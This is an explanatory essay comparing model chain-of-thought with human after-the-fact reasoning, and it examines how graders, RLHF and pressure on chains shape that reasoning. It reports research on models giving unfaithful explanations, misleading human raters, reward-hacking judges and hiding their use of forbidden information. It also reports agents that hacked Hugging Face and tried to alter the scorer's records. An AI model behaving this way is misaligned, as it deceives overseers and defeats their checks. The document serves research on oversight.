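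### Reading the answer before the chain begins

A model's activations are the numbers its layers compute as it processes text. A probe is a small, separate classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, such as the answer the model will give.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built probes for five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them reasoning models. The tasks were yes-or-no questions, and the probe read the activations at the last token before the chain, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the activations for the training questions that the model went on to answer with yes, did the same for no, and took the difference:

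w = μ_yes − μ_no.

The score for a new question is the cosine similarity between its activations and w, which measures how nearly the two point the same way. The measure of the probe's performance is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. The table shows averages over the five models.

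| Task | Accuracy without a chain | Accuracy with a chain | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this action socially acceptable? | 86% | 86% | 0.996 |
| Does this sentence contain an anachronism? | 78% | 80% | 0.996 |
| Is this sentence about sport plausible? | 72% | 82% | 0.91 |
| Does this follow from the premises? | 69% | 78% | 0.75 |

The chain did not improve accuracy on social acceptability questions, and the probe could read the answer almost perfectly before the chain began. The chain did improve accuracy on logical deduction, where the probe did much worse. The sports questions fit this pattern less well, because the answer was mostly readable in advance but the chain improved accuracy about as much as it did on logical deduction.

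A successful probe does not prove that the model has already decided. If a sentence puts an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima, the probe may be detecting only that something in the sentence looked wrong. When Cox and colleagues translated their probe directions into words, the nearest ones included "impossible" for anachronisms and "inappropriate" for social acceptability. They suggest that the model forms a general impression of this kind, which then determines the answer. This is quite close to what psychologists mean by intuition.

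They also took questions that the models had answered correctly and replaced the chain with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed, and on social acceptability no more than 2% did. But when they substituted a chain containing a mistake that implied the opposite answer, 52–78% of the answers about anachronisms changed, depending on the model, compared with 10–38% of those about social acceptability. So a model may not need its own chain to reach an answer, but may still change that answer when given a misleading chain.

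### Changing the answer from inside

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations as it writes, to see whether its behaviour changes. Cox and colleagues used w to steer towards the wrong answer, and compared the results with steering along random directions of the same size. In every case, answers flipped more often with w. In one example, the steered model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the answer it was being pushed towards. In another, the model correctly noted that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then called that same statement implausible.

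The Messi example looks like choice blindness, since an outside intervention changed the model's choice and the model produced a reason supporting it. But this was not the typical result. A judge model labelled a random sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering. In 47 of them, the conclusion followed from false premises, and in 40 the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow. In 108, more than half, the premises were false and the conclusion did not follow from them, so steering often just damaged the reasoning. Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, as Cox and colleagues acknowledge, and may partly have changed that answer directly.

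With GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model, the probes did considerably worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering with w flipped hardly more answers than random steering. Reinforcement learning may have made the answer depend more on the chain. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, had more success with reasoning models when they studied the decision whether to call an external tool. Their probe could sometimes detect this decision before the first token of reasoning. Steering flipped between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the chain often rationalized the new decision. This is a quick choice between two actions, which may be why the results are closer to those for the social questions than to those for the logic problems. *Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs on multiple-choice question answering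 tasks* reports a similar difference between tasks. Steering made models from three families invent chains to support the answer they were steered to, but post-hoc reasoning was less common in step-by-step mathematics.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Steering is artificial, but a prompt can also change a model's answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin asked three models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier reply attributed to the model itself, or a tag in the prompt marking one option as correct. If the model switched to the hinted option, they counted its reasoning as motivated. They then left out the chains that mentioned the hint. In the remaining chains, the hint was a cause that the explanation omitted, much like the position of the stockings.

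The probes used activations from before the chain began to predict whether the hint would change the answer. Their AUC was between 0.65 and 0.82, well above chance but far below the near-perfect scores for social acceptability, so the outcome was often either undecided at that point or at least hard to read. Even so, the probes distinguished answers that the hint had changed from answers that merely agreed with it about as well as GPT-5-nano, a monitor that read the whole chain. Hints changed answers least often on algebra problems and most often on questions of everyday knowledge.

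In one of the models, Qwen-3-8B, another probe predicted which option the hint had favoured. Its accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain, fell close to the 25% expected from guessing in the middle, and was back at 95% by the end. The hint stays in the prompt, so the model can attend to it at any point. It may do so again just before answering, after a stretch of text that has little to do with the hint.

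Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for post-hoc reasoning without planting any hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered no to both of these. In one chain of thought it compared the hemispheres, and in the other it treated "south of" as meaningless for places on different continents. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general bias towards yes or no on that type of question.

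The rates ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The rate for DeepSeek R1, another reasoning model, was 0.37%. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 3.2–19.6%, which fell once the researchers removed ambiguous questions. These models are now old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. They are also a poor estimate of how often chains are post-hoc, because the test only detects cases where a bias produces contradictory answers. If a model can correctly answer where the river is without reasoning and then writes a chain to match, it passes. Differences in which facts the model recalled may explain some of the failures, though in a median of 18% of the unfaithful pairs the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed.

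### When larger models settle on an answer

More recent studies measure when the answer becomes fixed. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. At each point in the chain, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways: using a probe, making the model answer immediately, and asking a monitor whether the text so far had revealed a conclusion. If the first two methods succeed long before the monitor does, the model is writing as if it were undecided when it no longer is.

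This gap appeared mostly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe predicted its final answer with over 90% confidence from the start. In 215 of 522 chains on this test, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate for DeepSeek-R1, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote. The difference between the two tests was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B.

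Expressions of doubt were partly genuine. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and changes of course appeared about twice as often per step in the other MMLU chains as in those 215. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when doubt appeared in a chain and when the probe's prediction shifted.

The early part of a chain may produce the answer and the rest may only justify it, as when someone works out a sum and then explains it. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models typically pass through unstable guesses and then move sharply, often in a single step, to a confident answer. The steps after that point leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of performance.

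### Strong and weak first beliefs

If an early impression shapes the answer, a stronger impression should leave the chain less to do. Wan and colleagues tested this by adding the model's initial belief, B, to the two stages of writing a chain c and then giving an answer a:

p(c, a | x, B) = p(c | x, B) × p(a | x, c, B).

B appears in both factors because it could affect both what the model writes and how closely it follows what it has written. Wan and colleagues could not observe B directly, so they used the probabilities the model gave each option when it answered without a chain of thought. They measured the strength of the belief by the entropy of those probabilities, scaled from 0 to 1, with lower entropy meaning a stronger belief. With five options, a model that gives 90% to one and divides the rest equally has an entropy of about 0.29, and a model that gives all five the same probability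 has an entropy of 1.

Most of the detailed results come from one model, Mistral-7B, on questions of everyday knowledge. When the model's belief was strong, it wrote shorter chains that said more about the favoured answer and less about why the others were wrong. Those chains were also more likely to support the original answer. This looks very much like the one-sided, lazy way Mercier and Sperber expect people to produce reasons. In the second stage, the quality of the chain had less effect on the final answer when the belief was strong.

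Some of this has an innocent explanation. Someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France has no need to argue against Lyon, and a confident model is often right. It becomes a problem when the model is confidently wrong, because writing a chain of thought rarely corrected those answers.

In a better test, one model had to answer questions using a chain of thought written by another. Wan and colleagues chose questions where the chain supported an answer that the answering model had not favoured. The model followed the chain in 38–51% of cases when its own belief was strong, and in 57–83% when it was weak. Some of the chains were wrong, so it was sometimes reasonable not to follow them. But the model, like people, gave weight to its prior belief as well as to the argument.

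### Moral and policy judgements

Models resemble the human pattern most on tasks where they already have a usable first impression, such as recalling facts, applying everyday knowledge and judging whether simple acts are acceptable. They resemble it much less on algebra, multi-step logic and hard science questions. Models probably also have a usable first impression on moral and policy judgements when the case is clear. The results on social acceptability questions support this, but many of those questions were very easy, such as whether "keeping things clean" was appropriate.

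Better evidence on policy comes from requests that a model must either refuse or fulfil. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open-weight reasoning models with thousands of harmful and harmless requests. A probe at the first token of the chain predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.84–0.95. They also cut chains off after the first 20% and sampled several responses from each beginning. They measured disagreement among these responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that refuse. This is 1 when the responses split evenly and 0 when they all agree. The average was below 0.2, which is about the value when one response in twenty differs from the rest.

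Turning the chain of thought on or off left the usual decision unchanged for 70–97% of requests. Where the decision did change, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones. Three of the models complied more often with both kinds, and the fourth refused more often. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that the decision comes from reasoning about the merits of each request.

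But the chain does affect some of these decisions. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four reasoning models, two of which Ri and colleagues also used. Each model wrote five chains for each request and five responses from each chain. Responses from the same chain agreed much more than responses from different chains did. The model's computation before the first token is the same every time it receives a given request, so if it refuses after one chain and complies after another, something in the sampled text must have made the difference. That could be a chance turn of phrase rather than an argument.

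The two results are compatible. Ri and colleagues found that little changes after the first fifth of the chain, but that first fifth could still decide a borderline case. Their probe also made mistakes, as expected if some requests were still undecided when the chain began.

Recognizing a problem is also different from acting on it. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) tracked the stances in a medical model's verbalized thoughts while it read unsafe requests and while it answered them. During reading, safety concerns appeared for 11 of the 14 requests the model later refused and for none of 20 harmless ones. An explicit intention to refuse appeared during reading for only 5 of the 14, but for all 14 once the model began to respond. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared and the model complied anyway. The sample is small, but it suggests that a probe could detect an early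 moral impression before the model has decided how to respond.

Moral deliberation can also change what a model does. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied two models, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3, that sometimes acted against their own moral judgement. Asking them to think about what was at stake before acting brought their choices closer to that judgement, more so than an equally long task with no moral content. On OLMo-3, however, just naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect, and only 8% of the model's reasoning chains finished within the 512-token limit.

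There is fairly good evidence that models settle clear policy cases early, at least for refusals by small open-weight models. The evidence is much weaker for hard dilemmas, where several principles conflict. Applying a policy that requires checking ten conditions against a long contract may be more like doing algebra than answering the question about the diary, and the chain could well produce the answer there. Whether it does also depends on the model. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments on MMLU, probes could decode the largest DeepSeek-R1 model's answers early in its chain. For the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. Larger models may therefore immediately answer some policy questions that smaller ones have to work through.

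## Human audiences and automated graders

Reasons that play no part in a decision can still change how other people judge it. The dieter's excuse about the last cookie, for example, may satisfy a listener who would otherwise disapprove. A model in training is judged by a grader that scores one response at a time. A convincing excuse can succeed with either the listener or the grader, but the two differ in what they can check and in what happens after they get something wrong.

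### How listeners protect themselves

The interactionist theory assumes that people who give reasons face listeners who are fairly hard to fool. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) describes how these listeners decide whom and what to believe. They consider a speaker's competence and goodwill, which both depend on the topic and the circumstances. You might trust a friend about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. By age three, children prefer informants who have been right before and who seem well-meaning.

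Listeners also check what a speaker says against what they already believe. Suppose you think Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so you have to either trust Lucy a little less or give up your belief that Gil is a doctor. Sperber and colleagues argue that this check takes little effort, because understanding Lucy's remark already brings the relevant beliefs to mind.

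Vigilance is compatible with trust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where people can relax because everyone pays some attention to everyone else. Vigilance is also not especially accurate. Even trained people are bad at spotting lies from a speaker's manner, and whole populations can accept an undeserved reputation because each person heard it from someone else. But a listener who believes a false excuse usually suffers some of the consequences, which gives her a reason to be more careful next time.

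An automated grader normally has few of these defences.

| | A listener in ordinary conversation | An automated grader in training |
|---|---|---|
| **What can it see?** | The speaker's words, manner and past conduct, and what other people say about them | Usually the task and the response, sometimes with a reference answer or a list of criteria |
| **Can it answer back?** | Yes, by asking questions and raising objections | Usually not; it returns a score |
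| **Does it remember?** | Yes, and it may tell others | Not from one response to the next |
| **Are its own interests at stake?** | Yes; a false belief can cost it money, time or safety | No |
| **Can it be replaced?** | Only partly; speakers can look for an easier audience, but they keep most of their relatives and colleagues | Yes; the developer can retrain it or swap it for another |
| **How often can the same weakness be tried?** | A few times before the listener catches on | Possibly millions of times |

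Developers can change some of the properties listed in the right-hand column. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of models that operate computer screens, describes a judging system called ProRe. Most judges only read a log of what the model did, but ProRe runs its own tests in the live environment, which is a way of answering back. Another system, WebRL, retrains its reward model (a model trained to predict scores) on recent output from the model it grades. This gives the grader something like a memory, although the survey treats robustness under prolonged training as an open problem.

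An automated grader judges far more arguments than a human listener does, and this may be the hardest difference between them to remove. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small models against other models that acted as judges. Their longest runs lasted 1,200 steps with batches of 1,024, which comes to at least 1.2 million graded responses. Suppose a kind of bad argument fools the judge but appears in only one response in 100,000. A person who hears ten excuses a day would hear it about once every 27 years. The training run would produce it about 12 times even if its frequency never changed, and its frequency would probably rise because training rewards each success.

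### What each kind of grader rewards

An exact check compares an answer with a known solution or runs a program through a set of tests. Style and confidence don't affect the result, and the chain of thought gets credit only through the answer. But an exact check can miss errors it doesn't test for. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, although the problems had 34 tests on average. They did this to imitate human evaluators, who wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The model learned to write programs that were partly wrong but still passed the evaluators' tests.

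Essays, advice and policy decisions have no answer key, so developers often use a model with a rubric, meaning a list of criteria. *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes a common arrangement. The judge receives the request x, the response o and one criterion c, and it outputs true or false. If w is the weight of the criterion, the reward is

r(x, o) = w if the judge outputs "true", and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a rubric for refund decisions includes the criterion "explains the decision by reference to the policy". A response that applied the policy scores w, but so does one that settled on a refund for some other reason and then cited the policy. The rubric rewards reasons that look relevant, whether or not the model based its decision on them.

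Training can't favour one response over another on the basis of a difference the judge doesn't detect. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which studies how useful judges are for training, gives the example of a group of eight responses: six score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. Under GRPO, the six each get an advantage of about +0.47. If three of them explain honestly how the model reached its answer and the other three give invented explanations, the update reinforces both kinds equally.

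A model judge can still make errors when it is given the right answer. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a judge model compared each response with a reference solution. The model being trained still came to produce short responses with no reasoning, which the judge consistently rewarded. A person with the answer key would be unlikely to make this mistake. Some weaknesses of model judges therefore have little to do with human gullibility, and research on human persuasion won't predict them.

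Human raters read with ordinary vigilance, but they often have little time and no way to question the writer, so they reward answers that look right on a quick reading. Because human ratings are also expensive, developers usually train a reward model to imitate them, and the reward model then scores the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

### What happened to human raters

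Wen and colleagues measured how RLHF affected people's ability to judge a model's answers. Their models had about 7 billion parameters and are long out of date, so the size of the effect may differ today. In one task, 35 people judged answers to questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, they saw two possible answers and the model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked. The raters judged responses from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

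| Task | Rise in approval after RLHF | Raters' error rate | Share of wrong responses that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The responses became more convincing but hardly more correct. In the first row, the raters were less accurate than chance after RLHF. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and had fewer of the common errors people usually check for.

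The raters' verdicts were not used as reward, so the persuasiveness carried over to people who had no part in training. Similarly, Howe and Carroll's small monitor accepted excuses it had never rewarded. The carryover is less surprising in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because the reward there imitated human judgement from the start.

The experiment removed much of human vigilance, so its results don't show that the models defeated it. Under these conditions, a human rater has more in common with an automated grader than with a colleague. Raters could not question the model, and they could not learn that one version was less trustworthy because nobody told them which version had written what. They also had only three minutes, and most people need about fifteen to read 5,000 tokens, so they had little to check an argument against.

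The programming results are harder to explain away. The students could run the programs and write their own tests, but they still made more errors when judging programs the model wrote after RLHF. They also had a small financial incentive to judge correctly.

### Judges that prefer a plausible explanation

Replacing human raters with stronger model judges does not obviously solve the problem. Liu and colleagues treated one large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and used its ratings to train smaller judges. The smaller judges then graded other models in training, and gpt-oss-120b scored the results. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, the models' scores from those judges kept rising while their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. This is called reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted.

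When the judges reasoned before scoring, the gold-standard score rose too, but the researchers read the responses and found that the trained models had learned to justify not doing what the user asked. The gold-standard judge gave these responses high scores even though its instructions included a rule meant to prevent such tricks. The same tactic also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, a trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on creative writing.

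Ordinary tests gave little warning of how the judges would perform in training. On a fixed set of responses, the judges that reasoned agreed with the gold standard only slightly more than those that did not. One reason tests and training differ is that a model's output changes as it learns. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that the reward model then has to score text that is less and less like its own training data. The paper also describes a "faithfulness bias", where a reward model favours a plausible explanation over one that reflects how the model reached its answer.

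Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show how this preference can arise. They gave Llama 3.1 8B algebra problems together with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told the model not to use it. Accuracy was 18 percentage points higher with the solution than without it, so the model was evidently using the book, but its responses seldom acknowledged this. The researchers then generated 16 responses to each problem and used a reward model to choose the best. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while the share of responses that acknowledged using the book fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Choosing the best of 16 responses is expected to improve accuracy, so the change in acknowledgments, which if anything became rarer, is more informative.

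The reward model gave correct answers a lower score when they contained an admission of using the book. This is not unreasonable, because the instructions forbade using it. But the reward model received only the text, so it could not distinguish a hidden breach from honest work. Ferreira and colleagues also trained models on the reward model's preferences, on this task and one about gender stereotypes. Reliance on the forbidden information increased in seven of eight comparisons, without a matching increase in admissions.

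*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports a similar preference. The researchers took pairs of responses in which a reasoning model gave the same answer to the same question but acknowledged the cue that had influenced it in only one. GPT-4o, standing in for a reward model, gave the unfaithful response the higher score in 63% of cases for a Gemini model and 71% for a Qwen model. Some prompts contained an instruction that might explain why acknowledging the cue lowered the score, but the preference remained strong for two cues with no such instruction. The researchers had no access to the reward models the developers had used, so the figures are only suggestive.

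Ferreira and colleagues reran the model with an unrelated solution in place of the right one. If the answer changed, they told the reward model that the original response had depended on the supplied solution, and this reduced misleading explanations. A manager can't rerun an employee's decision with one fact removed. A grader can therefore have better evidence than any human audience about whether a response depended on a particular fact, though someone first has to guess which fact to remove.

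### Whether the grader is an audience

A model can learn to satisfy a judge without representing the judge internally. The models that Liu and colleagues trained wrote no chain of thought, so they did not reason in writing about what the judge would accept. Training could have reinforced whichever excuses happened to earn reward.

Other models do write about being judged. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness (signs that a model recognises it is being tested) rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. But a model may recognise a test without imagining a reader, just as a student can notice a trick question without wondering what the examiner thinks of her.

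More detailed evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' chains of thought. Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They found a way to produce the required answers anyway, but believed that the scorer would also check a record of their actions to see whether they had used the intended method, a check OpenAI had never set up. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers. At least 20% of the agents in its sample also showed a clear interest in altering the record.

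These agents clearly modelled a judge in detail, but an agent can work out which outputs lead to which scores without caring what anyone thinks of it when no score is at stake. In the cases METR saw, agents that wrote about altering the record always said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, never people. They also showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, where they discussed the cheating openly. Someone worried about a reader's opinion would surely have altered those first.

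This inference has limits. METR is not sure why the agents ignored their chains of thought, and the agents may have believed that nobody would read what they wrote there. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, which could have encouraged that belief. The chains may also leave out considerations that mattered, and METR had to delegate much of its analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

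The other agents were the closest thing to a human audience in the incident. About 1,200 of them, which were supposed to work in isolation, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. Some acted as recruiters, persuading other agents to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' own results. One recruiter argued that its listener had no score left to lose and that hundreds of others would benefit, and asked it to honour a commitment. The listener could refuse, and the recruiter gave reasons suited to the listener's situation. At least in this respect, Mercier and Sperber's account fits the agents' dealings with one another better than their dealings with the scorer.

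### Examinations and audits

People face narrow graders too. An examiner may mark an anonymous script against a fixed scheme, without being able to question the candidate, and lose nothing if the candidate has memorised model answers. An auditor may check only a sample of the accounts. Candidates learn what earns marks and companies tidy the records that auditors usually request, which is similar to what models do when trained with rewards. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, likened the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them so that they can replace it.

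This restores much of the analogy and weakens any claim that only machines face a judge without memory or interests. Research on how people behave under tests and performance targets may therefore be a better guide to models in training than research on how people justify themselves to friends.

But human institutions often add checks that a single examination lacks. Sperber and colleagues describe certification, courts and peer review as institutional forms of epistemic vigilance. Doctoral examiners question the candidate and argue among themselves. Courts hear both sides and consider a witness's reputation as well as her testimony. A qualification becomes part of a person's reputation, and falsely claiming one can bring a penalty. These procedures can be inadequate or corrupt, as Sperber and colleagues acknowledge, but they give other people several chances to catch a bad argument after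 one examiner has accepted it.

Developers could build similar arrangements, with several judges, follow-up questions and later checks on what the first judge approved. Training would still involve far more attempts. Most students sit a given kind of examination a few times, and in between they deal with teachers, friends and employers who judge them in other ways. An examination would resemble reinforcement learning only if candidates sat it hundreds of thousands of times with the same marker and learned only from their marks.

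## Training pressure on the reasoning itself

A developer can read a model's chain of thought, score it, and adjust the model's parameters so that it writes different reasoning next time. Nobody can do this to a person's private thoughts, because other people can judge only what she says and does. A job candidate who thinks her interviewer is a fool can't be penalized for thinking so if she says she enjoyed the conversation.

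The contrast with human justification is less stark than it sounds, because a chain of thought is written text and only part of the model's computation. In some ways the model is like a pupil whose teacher marks her working as well as her answer. She can learn to write working that earns marks, whatever she was actually thinking. Training can remove useful information from the chain without making the answers worse on easy problems, but not easily on hard ones, where the model needs the chain.

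### Self-deception as a response to scrutiny

The nearest human counterpart to pressure on private reasoning comes from von Hippel and Trivers (2011), who argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Thoughts are private, but conscious lying produces cues that can give the liar away. Suppose a man is selling a car that he knows has a faulty gearbox. He may hesitate when the buyer asks about the noise. If he has persuaded himself that all old cars sound like that, he has no deceptive intent to reveal. Von Hippel and Trivers count it as a further advantage that self-deception spares him the mental effort of deliberate deception.

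If the theory is right, other people's scrutiny does affect private thought, but only indirectly and over many generations. The theory would also be a warning to developers, since it describes minds that came to hide their intentions because others were looking for signs of them.

However, few studies by 2011 had tested whether people who deceive themselves are better at fooling others, so most of the evidence von Hippel and Trivers cited for the theory that year concerned processes within individual people. Also, if listeners are as bad at spotting lies as Sperber and colleagues say, speakers gain little by removing the cues. A defender could reply that even a small risk of exposure makes self-deception worthwhile when exposure would badly hurt the liar, as in the repeated game, or that listeners do badly because self-deception works. The second reply is hard to test. A more useful prediction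 is that people should deceive themselves more when they face more listeners who might catch them.

Even if the theory is true, it may not describe what training does to a model. The car seller's belief changes, so he says what he thinks. Training that penalizes a suspicious chain of thought might change only the text and not the tendency behind the answer, which is more like the pupil who writes acceptable working. Or the model might write an innocent-looking argument and then actually follow it to the same bad answer. That would be more like self-deception, and harder for a monitor to detect, because the chain would be faithful.

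### Three routes into the chain

Training can affect the chain most directly through a grader that reads and scores it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. Two solve it properly, two cheat and say so in the chain, two cheat without saying so, and two fail. The grader gives a reward of 1 to any attempt that passes the tests. The developer then adds a penalty of 1 for any chain that states an intention to cheat. The table shows the reward for each attempt, with its advantage under GRPO in brackets.

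| Attempts | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Two solve the task properly | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1) |
| Two cheat and say so | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−1) |
| Two cheat silently | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1) |
| Two fail | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1) |

The penalty discourages open cheating but strengthens honest work and silent cheating equally. Which of the two takes over depends largely on how often the model already produces each. If the task is impossible, as many were in the Hugging Face incident, there is no honest success to reinforce, so training strengthens only silent cheating.

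Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied penalties for bad intentions in the chain in March 2025. The fear is that such a penalty produces a model that misbehaves as before but no longer says so. Later work treats this kind of damage as something researchers can produce on purpose. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, needed models with less informative chains for an experiment, and training against a monitor was one of three ways in which their test models had come to have them. (Once the monitor's verdict counts as reward, it is a grader in the sense used here.)

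The second route doesn't require a grader that reads the chain. Rewarding an answer also strengthens the reasoning before it, so a developer who rewards wrong answers also rewards the arguments that lead to them. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by rewarding models for choosing wrong answers suggested by a hint in the prompt. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the models often didn't record that they had used the hint and instead made up false justifications, which nobody had asked for or scored.

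The third route begins with training on the wording of the visible answer. Suppose a developer wants an insurance-claims model to note in its chain when a claim looks fraudulent, but penalizes replies that accuse the customer. The penalty can affect the chain in two ways. First, the same parameters produce both texts, so an update that makes "this looks fraudulent" less likely in replies may also make it less likely in the chain. Second, the reply depends on the chain that precedes it. If an accusation appears in 30% of replies when the chain mentions fraud and in 2% when it doesn't, and each accusation carries a penalty of 1, chains that mention fraud receive 0.28 less reward on average. Training therefore makes these chains rarer, even though the grader was not shown them and the developer wanted them.

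The second kind of spillover works through the same credit assignment as the second route, but the pressure comes from a rule about how the reply should sound rather than from the choice of answer. Developers impose many such rules because a commercial model has to be polite and discreet. Hiding the chain from the grader is not enough to protect it from this pressure. Drori, Marks and colleagues studied supervision of outputs alone in 2025, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that researchers have observed reinforcement learning on outputs changing the chain.

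The two kinds of spillover would need different remedies. Write k(a) for the penalty on the wording of a reply and r(a) for the rest of the reward. A developer could apply the penalty only to the tokens of the reply, so that the average update follows

E[ r(a) × ∇ log p(c | x) + ( r(a) − k(a) ) × ∇ log p(a | x, c) ].

Training would then no longer directly penalize chains that mention fraud when the reply is tactless. But the chain and the reply share parameters, so penalizing the reply could still make such chains less likely. To prevent that as well, the developer could use two models with separate parameters, one to write the chain and one to write the reply. The model that writes the chain would still learn to avoid the subject if it received the full reward.

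Besides requiring extra computation, these remedies make the chain a poorer guide to how the reply will sound, because they teach the model to write polite replies after blunt chains. In the insurance company's case, good manners require this difference between chain and reply. It would be more worrying if the chain contained a plan to insult the customer, because the remedies would leave the plan uncorrected.

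### Chains graded by accident

Developers have also accidentally applied pressure to chains. In some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models, language-model graders could see the chain of the model being trained. OpenAI discovered this after building an automated detector for such cases and scanning earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes.

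Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains to the reward function in the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had already affected a much smaller number of episodes near the end of Opus 4.6's training. Chains were also exposed in Opus 4's training after a miscommunication.

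OpenAI concluded that its own accident probably did little harm. It found no easily measurable difference in the scores when graders could see the chain, and its measure of monitorability (how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour) stayed roughly constant over the affected stages of training. It also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found the measure unaffected. When it deliberately applied various amounts of pressure to chains, nearly always on more samples than the accident had affected, the properties it examined changed little.

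Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw an early draft of OpenAI's account, broadly accepts this conclusion in its review. The reviewer says the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Most of his remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose a model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected chains and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal, and neither the average scores nor the monitorability measure would show it. The reviewer puts the probability of something like this at perhaps 3%.

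A small percentage can still amount to a lot of training. The reviewer guesses that the whole run used ten trillion tokens. If the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes, and seeing the chain changed its score in 1% of those, then 1.5 billion tokens of training would have put pressure on the chain. If the score changed in only 0.1%, the figure would still be 150 million. He assumes that the effect of pressure is proportional to its strength, so that pressure one ten-thousandth as strong has about the same effect as full pressure on one ten-thousandth as many episodes. He knows of no strong evidence against this. OpenAI's experiments are persuasive about the properties they measured, such as how confident a chain sounds, but rare admissions may respond to training at a different rate.

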